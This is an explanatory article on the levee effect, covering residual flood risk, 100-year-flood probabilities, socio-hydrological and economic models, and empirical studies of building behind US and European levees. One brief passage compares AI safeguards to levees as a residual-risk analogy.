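# The levee effect and how to state the risk that protection leaves behind

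## Levees, residual risk and the levee effect

A levee is a bank of earth, or sometimes a concrete wall, that runs along a river or coast and keeps high water off the low land behind it. The United States had about 25,000 miles of levees in the early 1990s, according to Pielke's *Nine Fallacies of Floods*. Levees usually work, so people build more houses behind them and stop preparing for floods. A flood that does get past the levee can then destroy far more than it would have on the old floodplain. This growth in exposure and loss of preparedness after flood protection is called the levee effect. Researchers also describe an opposite pattern, the adaptation effect, in which people who experience frequent floods adjust to them and lose less each time.

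A levee's designers choose a flood that it should hold, the design flood, and set the crest above the level that flood would reach. Water that rises above the crest runs over the top, which engineers call overtopping. A breach is a gap in the levee. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, note in their definition that a breach may open before or after the water reaches the crest, so a levee can breach in a flood it should have held. If an overtopped levee stays whole, only the water above its crest gets in, and the flow stops once the river drops below the crest. If the levee breaches, water keeps flowing in until the river falls below the bottom of the gap.

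The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) tells residents in *So, You Live Behind a Levee!* that "no levee is flood-proof." Nobody knows the largest flood a river can produce, so no height is certain to be enough. Each extra foot also takes more earth and land while guarding against a rarer flood, so at some point another foot costs more than the damage it would prevent.

### Risk in an invented town

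Flood researchers define risk by combining hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For example, a hypothetical town called Ferrybank has 400 houses on low ground by the river, each worth $250,000 with its contents. The hazard is the dangerous event and its yearly probability. In Ferrybank, the river rises high enough to reach the houses in one year out of ten. Exposure is the people and property the water would reach, which here means $100 million of houses and whoever is in them. Vulnerability is the share of this that the water destroys, assumed to be a fifth on average. Multiplying the three (10% × $100 million × 20%) gives an average loss of $2 million a year, but most years have no loss and a flood year costs about $20 million.

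Vulnerability is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it depends on what people do in the hours before the water comes. *Human Adjustment to Floods* (White, 1945) describes two shopkeepers in an Ohio River town during the flood of 1936, whose stores stood at the same height and did about the same trade. One moved the goods to higher land in the store's delivery trucks within six hours of the forecast, and paid $200 for the move plus the cost of redecorating. The other stacked the goods high enough to clear a five-foot flood, but the water rose several feet higher and the loss was $3,000.

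Suppose Ferrybank builds a levee that holds back anything up to a one-in-a-hundred-year flood. The chance of water in the houses falls from 10% a year to 1%. The floods that still get in are the deep ones, so assume they destroy 40% of what they reach. The average loss drops to $400,000 a year, a fifth of what it was.

That $400,000 is some or all of the residual risk, which is the risk that remains when a protective measure works as designed, plus the risk that it fails. The Congressional Research Service's *Levee Safety and Risk* describes both parts. Larger floods can overwhelm a levee, and a levee with poor design, construction or maintenance can fail. The National Academies' *Implementing Flood Risk Management Strategies* uses the term for the risk left after a community has taken all its measures, of which the levee is only one. Individual risk is another way of expressing risk, and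 it excludes property. It is the yearly probability that a person at a given place dies in a flood, and it need not change when more neighbours move in.

### The 100-year flood over a 30-year mortgage

The 100-year flood is a flood that the river has a 1% chance of equalling or exceeding in any one year. The name misleads people into expecting one per century, when two can come in successive years. Over the life of a mortgage the small yearly chance adds up. The probability of getting through one year without such a flood is 0.99, and of getting through thirty in a row 0.99 to the power 30, or 0.74. So the chance of at least one is

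1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26,

or about one in four. A levee built to a 200-year standard still leaves 1 − 0.995³⁰, about 14%. At 500 years the figure is 6%. Standards vary enormously: Di Baldassarre, Kreibich and colleagues (2018), in *An interdisciplinary research agenda to explore the unintended consequences*, give a range of 500 to 10,000 years for the Netherlands and typically 100 to 1,000 for many parts of Europe, the United States and Australia, with lower protection in most low-income countries.

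All of these percentages depend on the assumption that the levee holds back every flood below its design level and none above it. The US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE), which has built more than 10,500 miles of levees, describes four scenarios in *Flood Risk General Information*: a breach before overtopping, overtopping with a breach, overtopping without a breach, and the malfunction of a component of the system. The mortgage calculation leaves out the first and last. If Ferrybank's levee also had a 0.5% chance each year of failing in a flood below its design level, the 30-year chance of flooding would rise from 26% to 36%. The calculation can also overstate the risk, since spare height or a night of sandbagging may hold back a flood larger than the design allowed for. Rain, backed-up drains and groundwater can flood the protected side even if no water passes the levee, as the American Geosciences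 Institute's *What Levees Do and Do Not Do* points out.

The arithmetic also depends on the 1% being known and fixed. Di Baldassarre and colleagues stress that estimates of such rare floods are very uncertain. The chance can also change as the river does. White reported that neighbouring levee districts in the Illinois and Yazoo valleys had walled in so much of the channel that flood crests ran several feet higher than anyone had planned for. If a change like this raised the annual chance of a flood topping Ferrybank's levee to 2%, the 30-year chance would be 45%, even though the levee's height had not changed.

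In the United States, the 1% line also determines who is legally required to buy flood insurance, but it is not a safety standard. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps the zone of the 100-year flood as the Special Flood Hazard Area, where federally backed mortgages require flood insurance. When FEMA accredits a levee, it shows the levee on those maps as protecting against that flood. Accreditation removes the insurance requirement behind the levee and so affects take-up, the share of households that hold flood insurance.

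### Where the idea came from

In his University of Chicago thesis, submitted in 1942 and printed by the university in 1945, the geographer Gilbert White wrote, "Floods are 'acts of God,' but flood losses are largely acts of man." He objected to a federal policy under which officials seldom considered anything about a floodplain except whether an engineering work there would pay for itself. He described eight ways of adjusting to floods, including raising land, moving goods in an emergency, changing land use and buying insurance, and wanted planners to compare them all.

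Later writers usually trace the levee effect to this thesis. *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management* (2022), a review of 42 articles, for example, names White as the first of many scholars to show that more protection can bring more exposure. White himself was much more cautious about levees, writing that they "apparently do not cause major changes in land use in urban areas." He did warn that protection might attract enough building to raise average losses, but he was writing about reservoirs and channel works, and he based the warning on what he called "meager evidence". The fault he found in levees was that a flood that overtops them causes the maximum possible loss, whereas a reservoir too small for the flood still reduces the damage. He listed New Orleans among the cities on land "protected fully from flood", and he counted denser building behind new defences among their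 benefits, as when protection encouraged a business district to expand and rebuild.

So the thesis is weaker evidence for the levee effect than its reputation suggests, at least for levees themselves. White later led a group of six at Chicago that studied building on urban floodplains across the country. Resources' *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*, an account of their findings, contrasted that building with the $4 billion spent on reducing flood danger in the 21 years since 1936.

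The phrase "levee effect" comes from Tobin (1995). *The Levee Love Affair* is a commentary on the 1993 Midwest flood, when about 70% of the levees in the upper Midwest failed. In the definition that Pielke quotes, a levee may create a false sense of security, so that residents stop preparing for floods and development increases in the "so-called safe areas". If the levee then fails, losses can be greater than they would have been without it. Half a century after White, Tobin wrote that nobody had yet made a comprehensive study of the effect.

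Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, brought the idea wider attention and another name. Burby (2006), in *Hurricane Katrina and the Paradoxes of Government Disaster Policy*, called it the safe development paradox and argued that the federal government, by trying to make hazardous areas safer, had substantially increased the potential for catastrophic loss. Other authors call it a "safety dilemma" or a "levee paradox", the term used in *Flood levee influences on community preparedness*, a study of the Australian town of Lismore. "Levee effect" is now the most common of these terms.

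### Three claims under one name

Tobin's definition runs together several things that could be true or false separately, and much of the later writing does the same.

Researchers can establish that exposure grows behind levees by counting houses and people. Di Baldassarre and colleagues report that, in the Netherlands, the urban area that a flood could reach grew sixfold during the twentieth century. This increase alone does not establish the cause, because Dutch towns would have grown even without dikes.

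To show that levees cause growth, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened without them. Di Baldassarre and colleagues write that economic and population trends determine how much a country builds, while protection influences where it builds. The share of building on flood-prone land is therefore better evidence of the levee effect than the total amount of building. In the Netherlands, that share fell after the catastrophic flood of 1953, then rose from about 27% to about 31% as the country built new defences. The timing is consistent with the levee effect but doesn't prove it. Growth can also lead to levees, because a government that weighs costs against benefits, as White's engineers did, will build them where there is already much to protect or where it expects growth.

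The claim that total risk ends up higher than it would have been without the levee is much stronger, and it does not follow from the other two. Suppose that Ferrybank, feeling safe, triples to 1,200 houses. A flood that overtops the levee now costs $120 million instead of $40 million, but the average loss is $1.2 million a year, below the $2 million that the unprotected town was losing. Total risk rises only where exposure and vulnerability together grow by a larger factor than the levee cut the probability of flooding. An unprotected Ferrybank would probably have added some houses too, so the right comparison is with a loss above $2 million, which weakens the claim further. According to Di Baldassarre and colleagues, growth behind the Dutch defences likewise offset only part of the fall in risk. Elsewhere they accept that risk can end up higher in the medium to long term.

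Even where the levee effect occurs, the levee may have been worth building. Ports and city centres are often on low ground for good reasons, and letting people use that ground can be the purpose of the project. Losses that planners foresaw and accepted should be distinguished from losses the town did not expect.

### Moral hazard and risk compensation

Economists speak of moral hazard when people take risks whose cost others bear. White came closest to the modern argument when he wrote that public relief and publicly funded protection left the national treasury paying much of the cost for people who preferred to live on floodplains, and so "tacitly encouraged" more of them to come. In risk compensation, by contrast, people act less carefully because they feel protected, even if they bear every loss themselves.

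Moral hazard and risk compensation can both feed the levee effect, but it can also happen without either. A developer who builds on Ferrybank's old water meadow and sells every house before the next flood is a case of moral hazard. The developer may know the 26% figure but build anyway, because someone else will pay for the damage. A shopkeeper who used to carry stock upstairs each spring and stopped after the levee was built is compensating for lower risk, perhaps sensibly. A family from another county who buys one of the new houses, insures it in full at a fair price and keeps sandbags in the garage has neither shifted costs nor become careless, but still adds one house and several people to Ferrybank's exposure. These differences matter when choosing remedies. A warning might influence the shopkeeper, while the developer would respond to a charge. Neither would have any obvious effect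 on the family, who have already done what a warning would ask of them.

### AI deployments and their safeguards

An AI deployment is the release of a trained model for people and other software to use, for instance as a public chatbot or as an agent that handles a company's email and payments. A safeguard is a measure that makes such a system less likely to cause harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, or monitoring for abuse. The worry behind the comparison with levees is that if safeguards stop most failures, customers may give the system more work and check it less, and a failure that gets through will then reach further. Deployment exposure here means how many uses, users and connected systems an AI failure could affect.

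The same mechanism may operate outside flood control. *The Safe Development Paradox in Flood Risk Management* lists similar problems with stronger construction in earthquake zones, larger avalanche dams, sturdier housing in tornado country and the suppression of forest fires. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because a person attacking an AI system will search for its weakest point, as a river does not. Hydrologists can also estimate a yearly probability from long records of a river that changes slowly, while AI models and their uses change within months. The need for a residual-risk statement carries over most directly. Such a statement is a published account of what a protective measure does not stop, how often it fails and what follows if it does. Ferrybank's would have to include the 26%, the chance of an early breach, and the $120 million.

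## Models of how protection changes settlement and losses

A short inequality gives the condition for a levee to backfire, meaning that average losses end up higher than they would have been without it. Let p₀ be the yearly chance of a flood without the levee and L₀ the loss when one comes, and let p₁ and L₁ be the same figures with the levee in place. The average yearly loss goes up only if p₁L₁ is greater than p₀L₀, which means

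L₁ / L₀ > p₀ / p₁.

If a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the right-hand side is 10, and the loss per flood has to grow more than tenfold before the levee raises the average yearly loss. In Ferrybank a flood used to cost $20 million, so the threshold is $200 million. The deeper floods that top the levee destroy twice as much of each house, so the town would reach the threshold if it grew fivefold, from 400 houses to 2,000. If Ferrybank would have grown to 600 houses without the levee, L₀ is $30 million and the threshold rises to 3,000 houses.

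A smaller rise in the loss per flood can cancel the benefit when a town improves a levee it already has. Raising a 100-year levee to a 200-year standard only halves the yearly chance of flooding, so the gain disappears if the loss per flood doubles. A smaller rise is also enough when a levee is less reliable than its rating. If Ferrybank's levee has a 0.5% yearly chance of failing in a flood smaller than the one it is rated for, p₁ is 1.5% and the loss per flood needs to grow only by a factor of 6.7.

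A levee can still be worthwhile after the town crosses the threshold, because people benefit from living there. A house in Ferrybank lost an average of $5,000 a year before the levee (10% × 20% × $250,000) and loses $1,000 a year behind it. A family that values living by the river at $3,000 a year more than its next-best choice was right to stay away before and is right to move in now, provided that it bears the loss itself. If 2,000 such families come, the town has 2,400 houses and an average loss of $2.4 million a year, more than the old town's $2 million, yet each new family is $2,000 a year better off. This calculation leaves out deaths, the cost of the levee, and the difficulty of recovering when a flood hits 2,400 houses at once.

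### Floods, memory and settlement in one set of equations

The inequality gives how much a town would have to grow for a levee to backfire, but not how much growth a levee causes. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues (2013), in *Socio-hydrology*, built a model in which a flood changes where people live, which in turn changes the effects of the next flood. Risk studies usually fix the town's growth in advance and then add the floods.

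A simpler version is easier to follow. Di Baldassarre, Viglione and colleagues, in *Debates—Perspectives on socio-hydrology* (2015), used four variables: the share of the settlement that a flood destroys (F), the density of people on the floodplain on a scale from 0 to 1 (D), the height of the levee in metres (H), and the community's memory of past floods (M). With the group's parameter values filled in, the damage equation is

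F = 1 − exp[−(W + 0.2H) / 10] if W + 0.2H > H, and F = 0 otherwise.

W is the height the river would reach if there were no levee. The term 0.2H is there because a levee confines the river and so raises its floods, in this case by a fifth of the levee's own height. A 5-metre levee therefore holds back natural floods of up to 4 metres. Between floods, density and memory follow

dD/dt = 0.03 × [1 − D(1 + 5M)]

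dM/dt = −0.06M.

In the model, people fill the floodplain until density D reaches 1 if nobody remembers a flood, but they stop at 0.5 if memory is 0.2. Memory halves about every twelve years.

When a flood occurs, density immediately drops by F × D as people lose their homes and leave, and memory rises by the same amount. A "technological" society then raises its levee by 1.1 times the height by which the water exceeded it. A "green" society builds no levee and responds only by settling the floodplain less densely. The levee also decays, but at 0.002% a year this has little effect.

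Suppose that Ferrybank starts at a density of 0.8 with no memory of floods. The river rises 3 metres in year 0, year 10 and year 20, and then 6 metres in year 30. The equations give these losses, as a share of the most people the floodplain could hold:

| Year | Natural flood height | Loss with no levee | Loss with a 5-metre levee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 m | 21% | 0 |
| 10 | 3 m | 15% | 0 |
| 20 | 3 m | 12% | 0 |
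| 30 | 6 m | 19% | 46% |
| Total | | 67% | 46% |

Without a levee, three identical floods do less damage each time, which is the adaptation effect. With the levee, those floods never reach the town, density climbs to 0.92, and the 6-metre flood does more than twice as much damage as it does without the levee. So the same equations also produce the levee effect. Most of the extra damage in year 30 comes from having more people in the flooded area, since density without the levee is only about 0.42. The extra metre of water that the levee adds to the flood contributes much less.

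The town with the levee still loses less over the thirty years, and more people use the floodplain throughout. So even in a model designed to display the levee effect, a levee can make the worst flood more damaging and still reduce total losses. In Di Baldassarre and colleagues' own run, with flood levels that rise over time, the green society loses between 5% and 25% in each flood. The technological society loses nothing between 1955 and 2045, then around 70% in 2048. They conclude that green societies tend to be "less affected", which is true of the worst single flood but not necessarily of the average yearly loss. They have a reason to concentrate on the worst flood, because a study they cite of historical disasters found that recovery times rise very rapidly once losses pass 60%.

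### What the equations assume

In this model, memory affects how many people live on the floodplain but not F, the share of the settlement that a given flood destroys. The model therefore leaves out precautions like those of the shopkeeper who trucked the stock uphill in 1936. Some of the fall in losses isn't due to memory. With memory switched off, the loss from the second flood in the table would be 18% instead of 21%, because ten years is too short for the floodplain to refill. Adaptation looks different in the real cases that the group wants to explain. On the Meuse, the flood of 1995 did far less damage than a similar one in 1993. It is hard to believe that enough people moved away in two years to account for that, so people must have prepared better where they were.

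The damage equation also assumes, in effect, that a levee breaches whenever water overtops it and never breaches otherwise. Once the water passes the crest, F depends on the full height of the river, as though the levee were not there. Treating every overtopping as a breach makes levees look less effective than they are, while ignoring breaches below the crest makes them look more effective.

None of the parameters comes from fitting the model to a real place. The group chose eleven values for the 2013 version, which describes an invented settlement called WetTown, and took values from other publications for the 2015 version. The growth rate of 3% comes from a paper on disaster recovery and the ancient Maya, and the value of 0.2 for raised floods comes from measurements at river gauges. The group cited its own earlier work for the rate of forgetting, on which the levee effect depends heavily.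 When it varied that rate, the technological society's losses were larger the faster it forgot.

The group infers from this that efforts to raise awareness are crucial. The inference goes beyond the model, in which only floods create memory and memory always makes people settle less densely. Running the model therefore cannot test whether a leaflet or a map would have the same effect. If anything, the evidence behind the model's assumption weighs against the inference. In one set of 400 interviews that Di Baldassarre and colleagues cite, 90% of people in flood-prone areas named experience of a flood as the main source of their awareness, and only 5% mentioned official information.

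The WetTown model adds the cost of building levees. Its simulated town can move towards the river or away from it, and grows faster the closer it is. The group ran the model through 2,000 years of floods with levees at three prices. When levees are cheap, the town builds them straight after its first flood, and when they are very expensive, it never can. At the middle price, it cannot afford one until about year 700. It then moves closer to the river, the small floods stop, and the rare large ones become catastrophic.

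Whether cheap levees make WetTown richer in the long run depends on how quickly they wear out. The town with cheap levees grows the slowest of the three if its levees lose about half their height in 200 years, but the fastest if they lose about 5%. The rate of wear is an assumption, and the model provides no basis for choosing between the two values.

Later versions add more human behaviour. Viglione, Di Baldassarre and colleagues (2014), in *Insights from socio-hydrology modelling on dealing with flood risk*, examined collective memory, trust and attitudes to risk. *Socio-hydrological modelling* (2020) added reservoirs and simulated future scenarios for Brisbane, where reservoir operators' memory of floods strongly influenced the risk.

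The group calls its 2013 model an "educated hypothesis" and not a predictive tool, which seems right. It began with patterns that researchers had already reported, from New Orleans to Bangladesh, and looked for assumptions that would reproduce them. Success shows that a few plausible assumptions are sufficient for both effects, but it is not further evidence that the effects occur or that forgetting causes them. The group wants researchers to check such models against general patterns as well as one town's data, since a model with enough parameters can easily fit a single town, but a modeller who knows the general patterns in advance can also match those.

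### Households and governments across the European Union

A more detailed simulation gives some idea of how close real places might come to the backfire threshold. In *The safe development paradox*, Haer, Husby and colleagues (2020) simulated floods in the European Union up to 2050 with an agent-based model, in which each actor follows a decision rule and the actors' choices interact. The actors are regional governments and the households in each cell of a fine grid.

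In one model, governments weigh the cost of higher dikes against the damage they would prevent over a century. "Reactive" governments do this only after a flood, and "proactive" ones do it every six years. Households decide each year whether to protect their buildings, by comparing the expected utility of paying for protection with that of doing nothing. Owners can seal an existing building, which prevents 85% of the damage, and people who build a new one can raise it by a metre. A higher dike lowers the chance of a flood, which makes both measures less attractive.

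Households also misjudge the chance of a flood, overestimating it just after one has happened and underestimating it later. The index behind this error is 1 in a flood year and shrinks by a factor of 1.6 in every year without one, so it halves in about eighteen months. In the 2015 socio-hydrological model, memory takes eight times as long to halve. The two quantities are not identical, but such a large gap suggests that researchers know little about how fast communities forget.

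In Haer and colleagues' model, average yearly flood damage is lower under proactive governments than under reactive ones, but a single extreme flood does more damage. By 2050, yearly damage to residential buildings averages about €4.5 billion with proactive governments and about €10 billion with reactive ones. Under proactive governments, however, a 100-year flood causes an average of 4.4% more damage and a 1,000-year flood 8.6% more. The main reason is that fewer households protect their own buildings, as the average share of residential area with such protection falls from 39% to 36%.

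By the test at the start of this section, Europe as a whole has a levee effect in this simulation, but it is far too small for protection to increase average losses. The loss per extreme flood grows by less than a tenth, while the average yearly loss falls by more than half. In a few regions, however, the damage from an extreme flood doubles, which would be enough to cancel the benefit of a levee that only halved the chance of flooding.

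Haer and colleagues set the speed at which people move in behind new dikes as an input to their simulation. They took it from one study of Dutch municipalities between 1960 and 2000, where new protection added up to about one percentage point a year to population growth, and treated it as an upper bound for the rest of Europe. With this input, 76 million people live in flood-prone areas by 2050 under proactive governments, compared with 66 million in the baseline projection. If an extra 1% a year continued indefinitely, a protected town would take about 70 years to become twice as large as an otherwise identical unprotected town, and about 230 years to become ten times as large. So protection seems more likely to backfire through population growth alone when it modestly improves an old levee than when it is the first levee on an open river. When Haer and colleagues doubled the effect on growth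 in a test on three countries, damage from extreme floods rose by only about 6%.

They then tried two remedies. The first was a building code requiring builders to raise new houses where this is worth the cost. With the code, the difference in extreme-flood damage between proactive and reactive governments shrank to under 2% in the median region. The second was incentives for households to flood-proof, such as tax reductions or insurance discounts. These more than offset the levee effect, as damage under proactive governments fell below the level under reactive ones, by 21% in the median region for a 100-year flood and 9% for a 1,000-year flood.

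However, the simulation contains no tax reduction or discount. Haer and colleagues represented the incentives by removing the households' misjudgement, so that everyone knows the true odds and acts on them. Their households also have no budget limits, and they acknowledge that such limits would reduce the number of buildings protected. The result is a reasonable estimate of what flood-proofing could achieve if a policy worked perfectly. Estimating how well a real discount would work requires evidence from outside the model.

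### Building in the expectation of a levee

In all of these models, people build behind levees partly because they have forgotten about floods or misjudge them. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) instead describes people who make no mistakes. The paper is about economic planning in general. Its examples include inflation, patents and tax credits, and it discusses the floodplain in one paragraph.

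Suppose society would be best off with no houses on a certain floodplain, but if houses were built there anyway, levees to protect them would be worth the cost. People would stay away if they were sure that the government would never build levees. But they can see that once enough of them have moved in, protecting them will be the government's best choice. So they build their houses, and "the army corps of engineers subsequently builds the dams and levees."

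In this example, the government builds the levee after the houses and because of them. At each point it does what is best from then on, including for the distant future. But by the time it decides about the levee, the houses are already there, so it has no reason to consider that people built them because they expected a levee. Kydland and Prescott call such a policy "consistent" and show that it is generally worse than a plan the government could commit to at the outset.

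*Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria* (King, 2006) models the paragraph as a small game and finds a complication. In an example with invented numbers that meet King's conditions, everyone has an income of 100, and living on the floodplain is worth an extra 5 to each person. A dam costs every taxpayer 10, wherever they live. Without a dam, floods reduce a floodplain resident's income to 60.

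| | No dam | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives elsewhere | 100 | 90 |
| Everyone lives on the floodplain | 65 | 95 |

The best outcome is 100, with an empty floodplain and no dam. If the government can bind itself never to build, people get that outcome, because moving in would leave them with 65. If it cannot, there are two stable outcomes. In one, people expect the floodplain to stay empty, so they expect no dam and keep away. In the other, they expect a crowd and therefore a dam. They will have to pay for the dam wherever they live, so they move in and get 95 instead of 90. Everyone is then worse off than if the floodplain had stayed empty, but nobody can do better by leaving.

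Kydland and Prescott described only the outcome in which many people settle on the floodplain. In King's game, that outcome requires a failure of coordination among settlers as well as a government that cannot commit to not building the dam. A single settler whose choice decided whether the dam was built would stay away even if the government could not commit. This fits the history of floodplains fairly well, since levees are often built for suburbs but rarely for a lone farmhouse.

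A law against building on the floodplain would solve the problem, as Kydland and Prescott noted. So would a promise that people believed. *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives "no flood relief, period" as an example of such a rule. But once the floodplain is crowded, the government would do better to break the promise, and the settlers know this. A warning would achieve nothing, because the settlers already understand the flood risk and are counting on the levee.

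### The 1936 Flood Control Act

Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, applied Kydland and Prescott's idea to the largest flood-control programme in American history. The Flood Control Act of 1936 funded 202 projects, and its levees and floodwalls protect about 5% of US land. Using census data from 59 metropolitan areas between 1940 and 2010, Ouazad and Kahn compared neighbourhoods just inside the boundary of a leveed area with those just outside. The boundary typically follows the line where the ground reaches the height of the levee's crest. Physical danger changes gradually across that line, but the land's official classification as leveed changes abruptly.

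House values inside the boundary were 15% to 21% lower in 1940 and later caught up. In a broader comparison of leveed neighbourhoods with others in the same county, values had risen by about 15% by 1960, and the gain then shrank to about 9%. The leveed neighbourhoods also became whiter, with the share of Black residents falling by 2.6 percentage points by 2010 relative to other neighbourhoods in the county. In some of the boundary comparisons, the long-run fall was 5 or 6 points.

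The results conflict on population density, the most important outcome for the levee effect. In the boundary comparisons, which Ouazad and Kahn prefer, leveed areas became denser between 1950 and 2010. In the county comparison, they gained people and houses for about four decades after the Act but had fewer of both by 2000 and 2010, and the total value of their housing did not change significantly. Either pattern is possible in theory, because safer land can draw in more people or attract buyers who want more space and can pay for it. Exposure grew according to the boundary estimates, but according to the county estimates, the levees may have made individual houses more expensive without leaving more people or property in the way of a flood.

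Ouazad and Kahn's result on commitment comes from a simulation, because the US government did not bind itself in 1936 and census records cannot show what would have happened if it had. They used the census data to estimate people's moving costs and how much people value dense neighbourhoods, neighbours of their own race and leveed land. They then let a simulated government choose where and when to build. If the government can commit, it builds a levee system and lets it gradually decay, and people settle accordingly. If it cannot, it keeps adding to the system, and the flow of people into the floodplain is three to four times larger. The chance that a neighbourhood lies behind a levee also rises roughly threefold, from 0.46% to 1.342%.

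The people in this simulation correctly foresee what the government will do, as they do in Kydland and Prescott. The multiple is therefore an estimate of how much commitment would matter if everyone had this foresight. It is not a test of whether Americans moved to floodplains after 1936 because they expected levees.

In another of their simulations, a levee lasts for one decade and then disappears. House prices on the formerly protected land stay high and people remain there for decades, exposed to flooding, because moving is expensive and people like to live where others already do. The simulated households gain at first, but from the second or third decade onwards they are worse off than if there had been no levee.

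### Forgetting or foresight

The socio-hydrological models and Kydland and Prescott's example both end with houses behind a levee, so researchers cannot distinguish them by counting those houses, but could by looking at when they were built. If people build because they have forgotten the last flood, construction should pick up slowly in the years after the levee is finished. If they build because they expect protection, some construction should start earlier, when a levee becomes likely or a legislature funds it. Ouazad and Kahn's data are too coarse to test this, with only one observation per decade, and their main comparisons do not use each levee's completion date. Matching building permits to the dates when levees were announced and completed would be a better test.

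The answer would affect what a town should do. People who have forgotten a flood might respond to a reminder, but people relying on a future levee would respond only to a credible refusal to build one. Most towns probably have some of each, along with families who know the risk and have decided that living by the river is worth it.

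## Land and housing records of building behind levees

Counting houses before and after a levee is built is a poor way to measure its effect, because governments build levees where people already live or where they expect people to settle, and those places would probably have grown anyway. In Houston, Miami and Tampa, flood control "helped stabilize a trajectory of rapid growth that was already underway", according to *Flood control and metropolitan development in Houston, Miami and Tampa, 1935-1985* (2018). A before-and-after count in those cities would include growth that had begun without flood control.

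A flood researcher told UC Davis that the levee at Natomas, on the edge of Sacramento, was a "field-of-dreams levee" that enclosed largely undeveloped floodplain before billions of dollars of new construction went up behind it. Even this sequence does not prove that the levee caused the construction. Sacramento had no shortage of people or developers, and a developer who already planned to build at Natomas had good reason to want the levee finished first.

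### Subtracting the growth that would have happened anyway

Researchers usually deal with this problem by taking the change behind a levee and subtracting the change over the same years in a similar place without one, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Ferrybank added 10 houses a year before its levee and 24 a year afterwards, while Millham, a similar town with no levee, went from 10 to 16. Ferrybank's rate rose by 14 and Millham's by 6, so the estimated effect of the levee is 8 houses a year. The comparison also works with ratios. Ferrybank's rate grew by a factor of 2.4 and Millham's by a factor of 1.6, and 2.4 / 1.6 = 1.5, so the levee is estimated to have raised the rate of building by 50%.

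This estimate is right only if the two towns would have changed alike without the levee. If the government chose Ferrybank because a railway was about to reach it, the railway caused some of the extra building and the estimate is too high. The estimate could also be too low, because builders who expected the levee may have started early, as Kydland and Prescott's argument predicts, and their houses would count toward the "before" rate.

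Builders may also have come to Ferrybank from Millham. If 2 of Ferrybank's 24 houses a year would otherwise have been built in Millham, then Millham would have built 18 a year without the levee, and presumably Ferrybank would have too. The levee's true effect is then 6 houses a year, although the method still gives 8. The effect on total flood losses also depends on where the houses would otherwise have been built. A house loses an average of $1,000 a year behind the levee and $5,000 on an unprotected floodplain, so building behind the levee reduces total losses if the house would otherwise have been on an unprotected floodplain and increases them if it would have been on a hill. A count of new houses behind the levee doesn't show where they would otherwise have been built.

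### Urban land, houses and property values in the United States

In *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, Ding and colleagues (2023) combined records of thousands of levee systems from the National Levee Database with about 70 years of annual land-use maps from the US Geological Survey. They aligned the records by each levee's year of construction and measured how fast urban land spread before and after it, both in the protected floodplains and in the surrounding counties. The county comparison matters because American towns were also spreading over high ground in those decades. After construction, urban growth accelerated more in the protected floodplains than in their counties, and the effect was stronger in the central and western United States.

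Individual counties varied widely. The team shows raw growth curves for nine: three grew faster after the levee, three grew more slowly, and three grew so unevenly that the team suspects both gaps in the data and more complicated patterns of growth. The curves are weak evidence for or against the levee effect because they don't show how each county would have grown without a levee. If a county's main employer closed, for example, its overall growth could slow even while its floodplain filled faster than it otherwise would have. But the variation does show that a national average is a poor forecast for any one levee.

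Ding and colleagues also found that the acceleration behind levees eventually reversed, and they suggest that regulation and legislation were responsible. This reversal was in the rate of building. Suppose Ferrybank's rate later falls from 24 houses a year to 8 while Millham's stays at 16. Ferrybank is now growing more slowly than its neighbour, but the number of houses that a flood topping the levee would reach still rises each year.

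The team defines the levee effect as the urban expansion that accompanies levees, but writes that a more desirable definition would include the risks. A land-use map can show that a field has become a street, but not how many people live there, what their houses are worth or whether they keep their valuables upstairs.

Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, counted houses instead of urban land. They used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts that measures effects as ratios, like the 1.5 for Ferrybank. They found that new levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50% compared with areas without levees. They also used a duration model, which estimates the time until an event such as construction on a plot, and found that the effect had weakened but was still present decades later.

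A 50% rise in the rate of building produces a much smaller percentage rise in the number of houses. If Ferrybank builds 24 houses a year instead of 16, after thirty years it has 1,120 houses instead of 880, or 27% more. If the extra building fades steadily to nothing over those thirty years, the town has 1,000 houses, or 14% more. The levee would raise average losses only if Ferrybank had about five times as many houses as it would have had without one. This is consistent with Georgic and Klaiber's conclusion that extra development may "partially" offset further investment in levees.

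A levee could multiply the number of houses by ten or more on an empty floodplain where almost nobody would build otherwise, and an average across many areas would hide this. Natomas may be such a case, but one would need to know how much of it developers would have built on without levees.

*Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses* (Longenecker, 2019) uses residential tax parcels in eight American cities, including Minot, Tulsa and Sacramento. The parcels record the value of each property, so they come closer to measuring the money at stake than urban area or the number of houses does. The thesis compares homes behind levees with homes off the floodplain, before and after construction. It finds that levees were associated with a rise in the value of homes at risk of flooding, and that homes became more vulnerable to losses because levee accreditation removed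 the requirement to insure them.

Modern tax parcel records cover only buildings that still stand, so they omit houses that a flood destroyed in 1920 or that a city later cleared. More of these houses will have stood on the floodplain than on high ground, so the floodplain can look emptier before the levee was built than it really was. That would make the levee's effect look too large.

### What house prices can say about complacency

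In *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, Bradt and Aldy (2025) found that home values rose by 3% to 4% behind levees and fell by 1% to 5% nearby. They compared successive sales of the same homes, which removes most differences between houses. The nearby homes lost value because a levee can push floodwater onto them. The sales records go back only to 1990, so the study covers levees that USACE built after that year, as Bradt and Aldy explain in their 2023 draft.

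Well-informed buyers would pay more for a house with a lower chance of flooding, so the price rise alone does not show that people behind levees feel too safe. For a Ferrybank buyer who will bear any flood losses personally, the levee cuts the average loss from $5,000 a year to $1,000. At an interest rate of 5%, that permanent saving of $4,000 a year is worth $80,000. A buyer who believes that the levee can never fail counts a saving of $5,000 a year, worth $100,000. Only the extra $20,000 reflects complacency, and a researcher would need to know the true risk to identify it.

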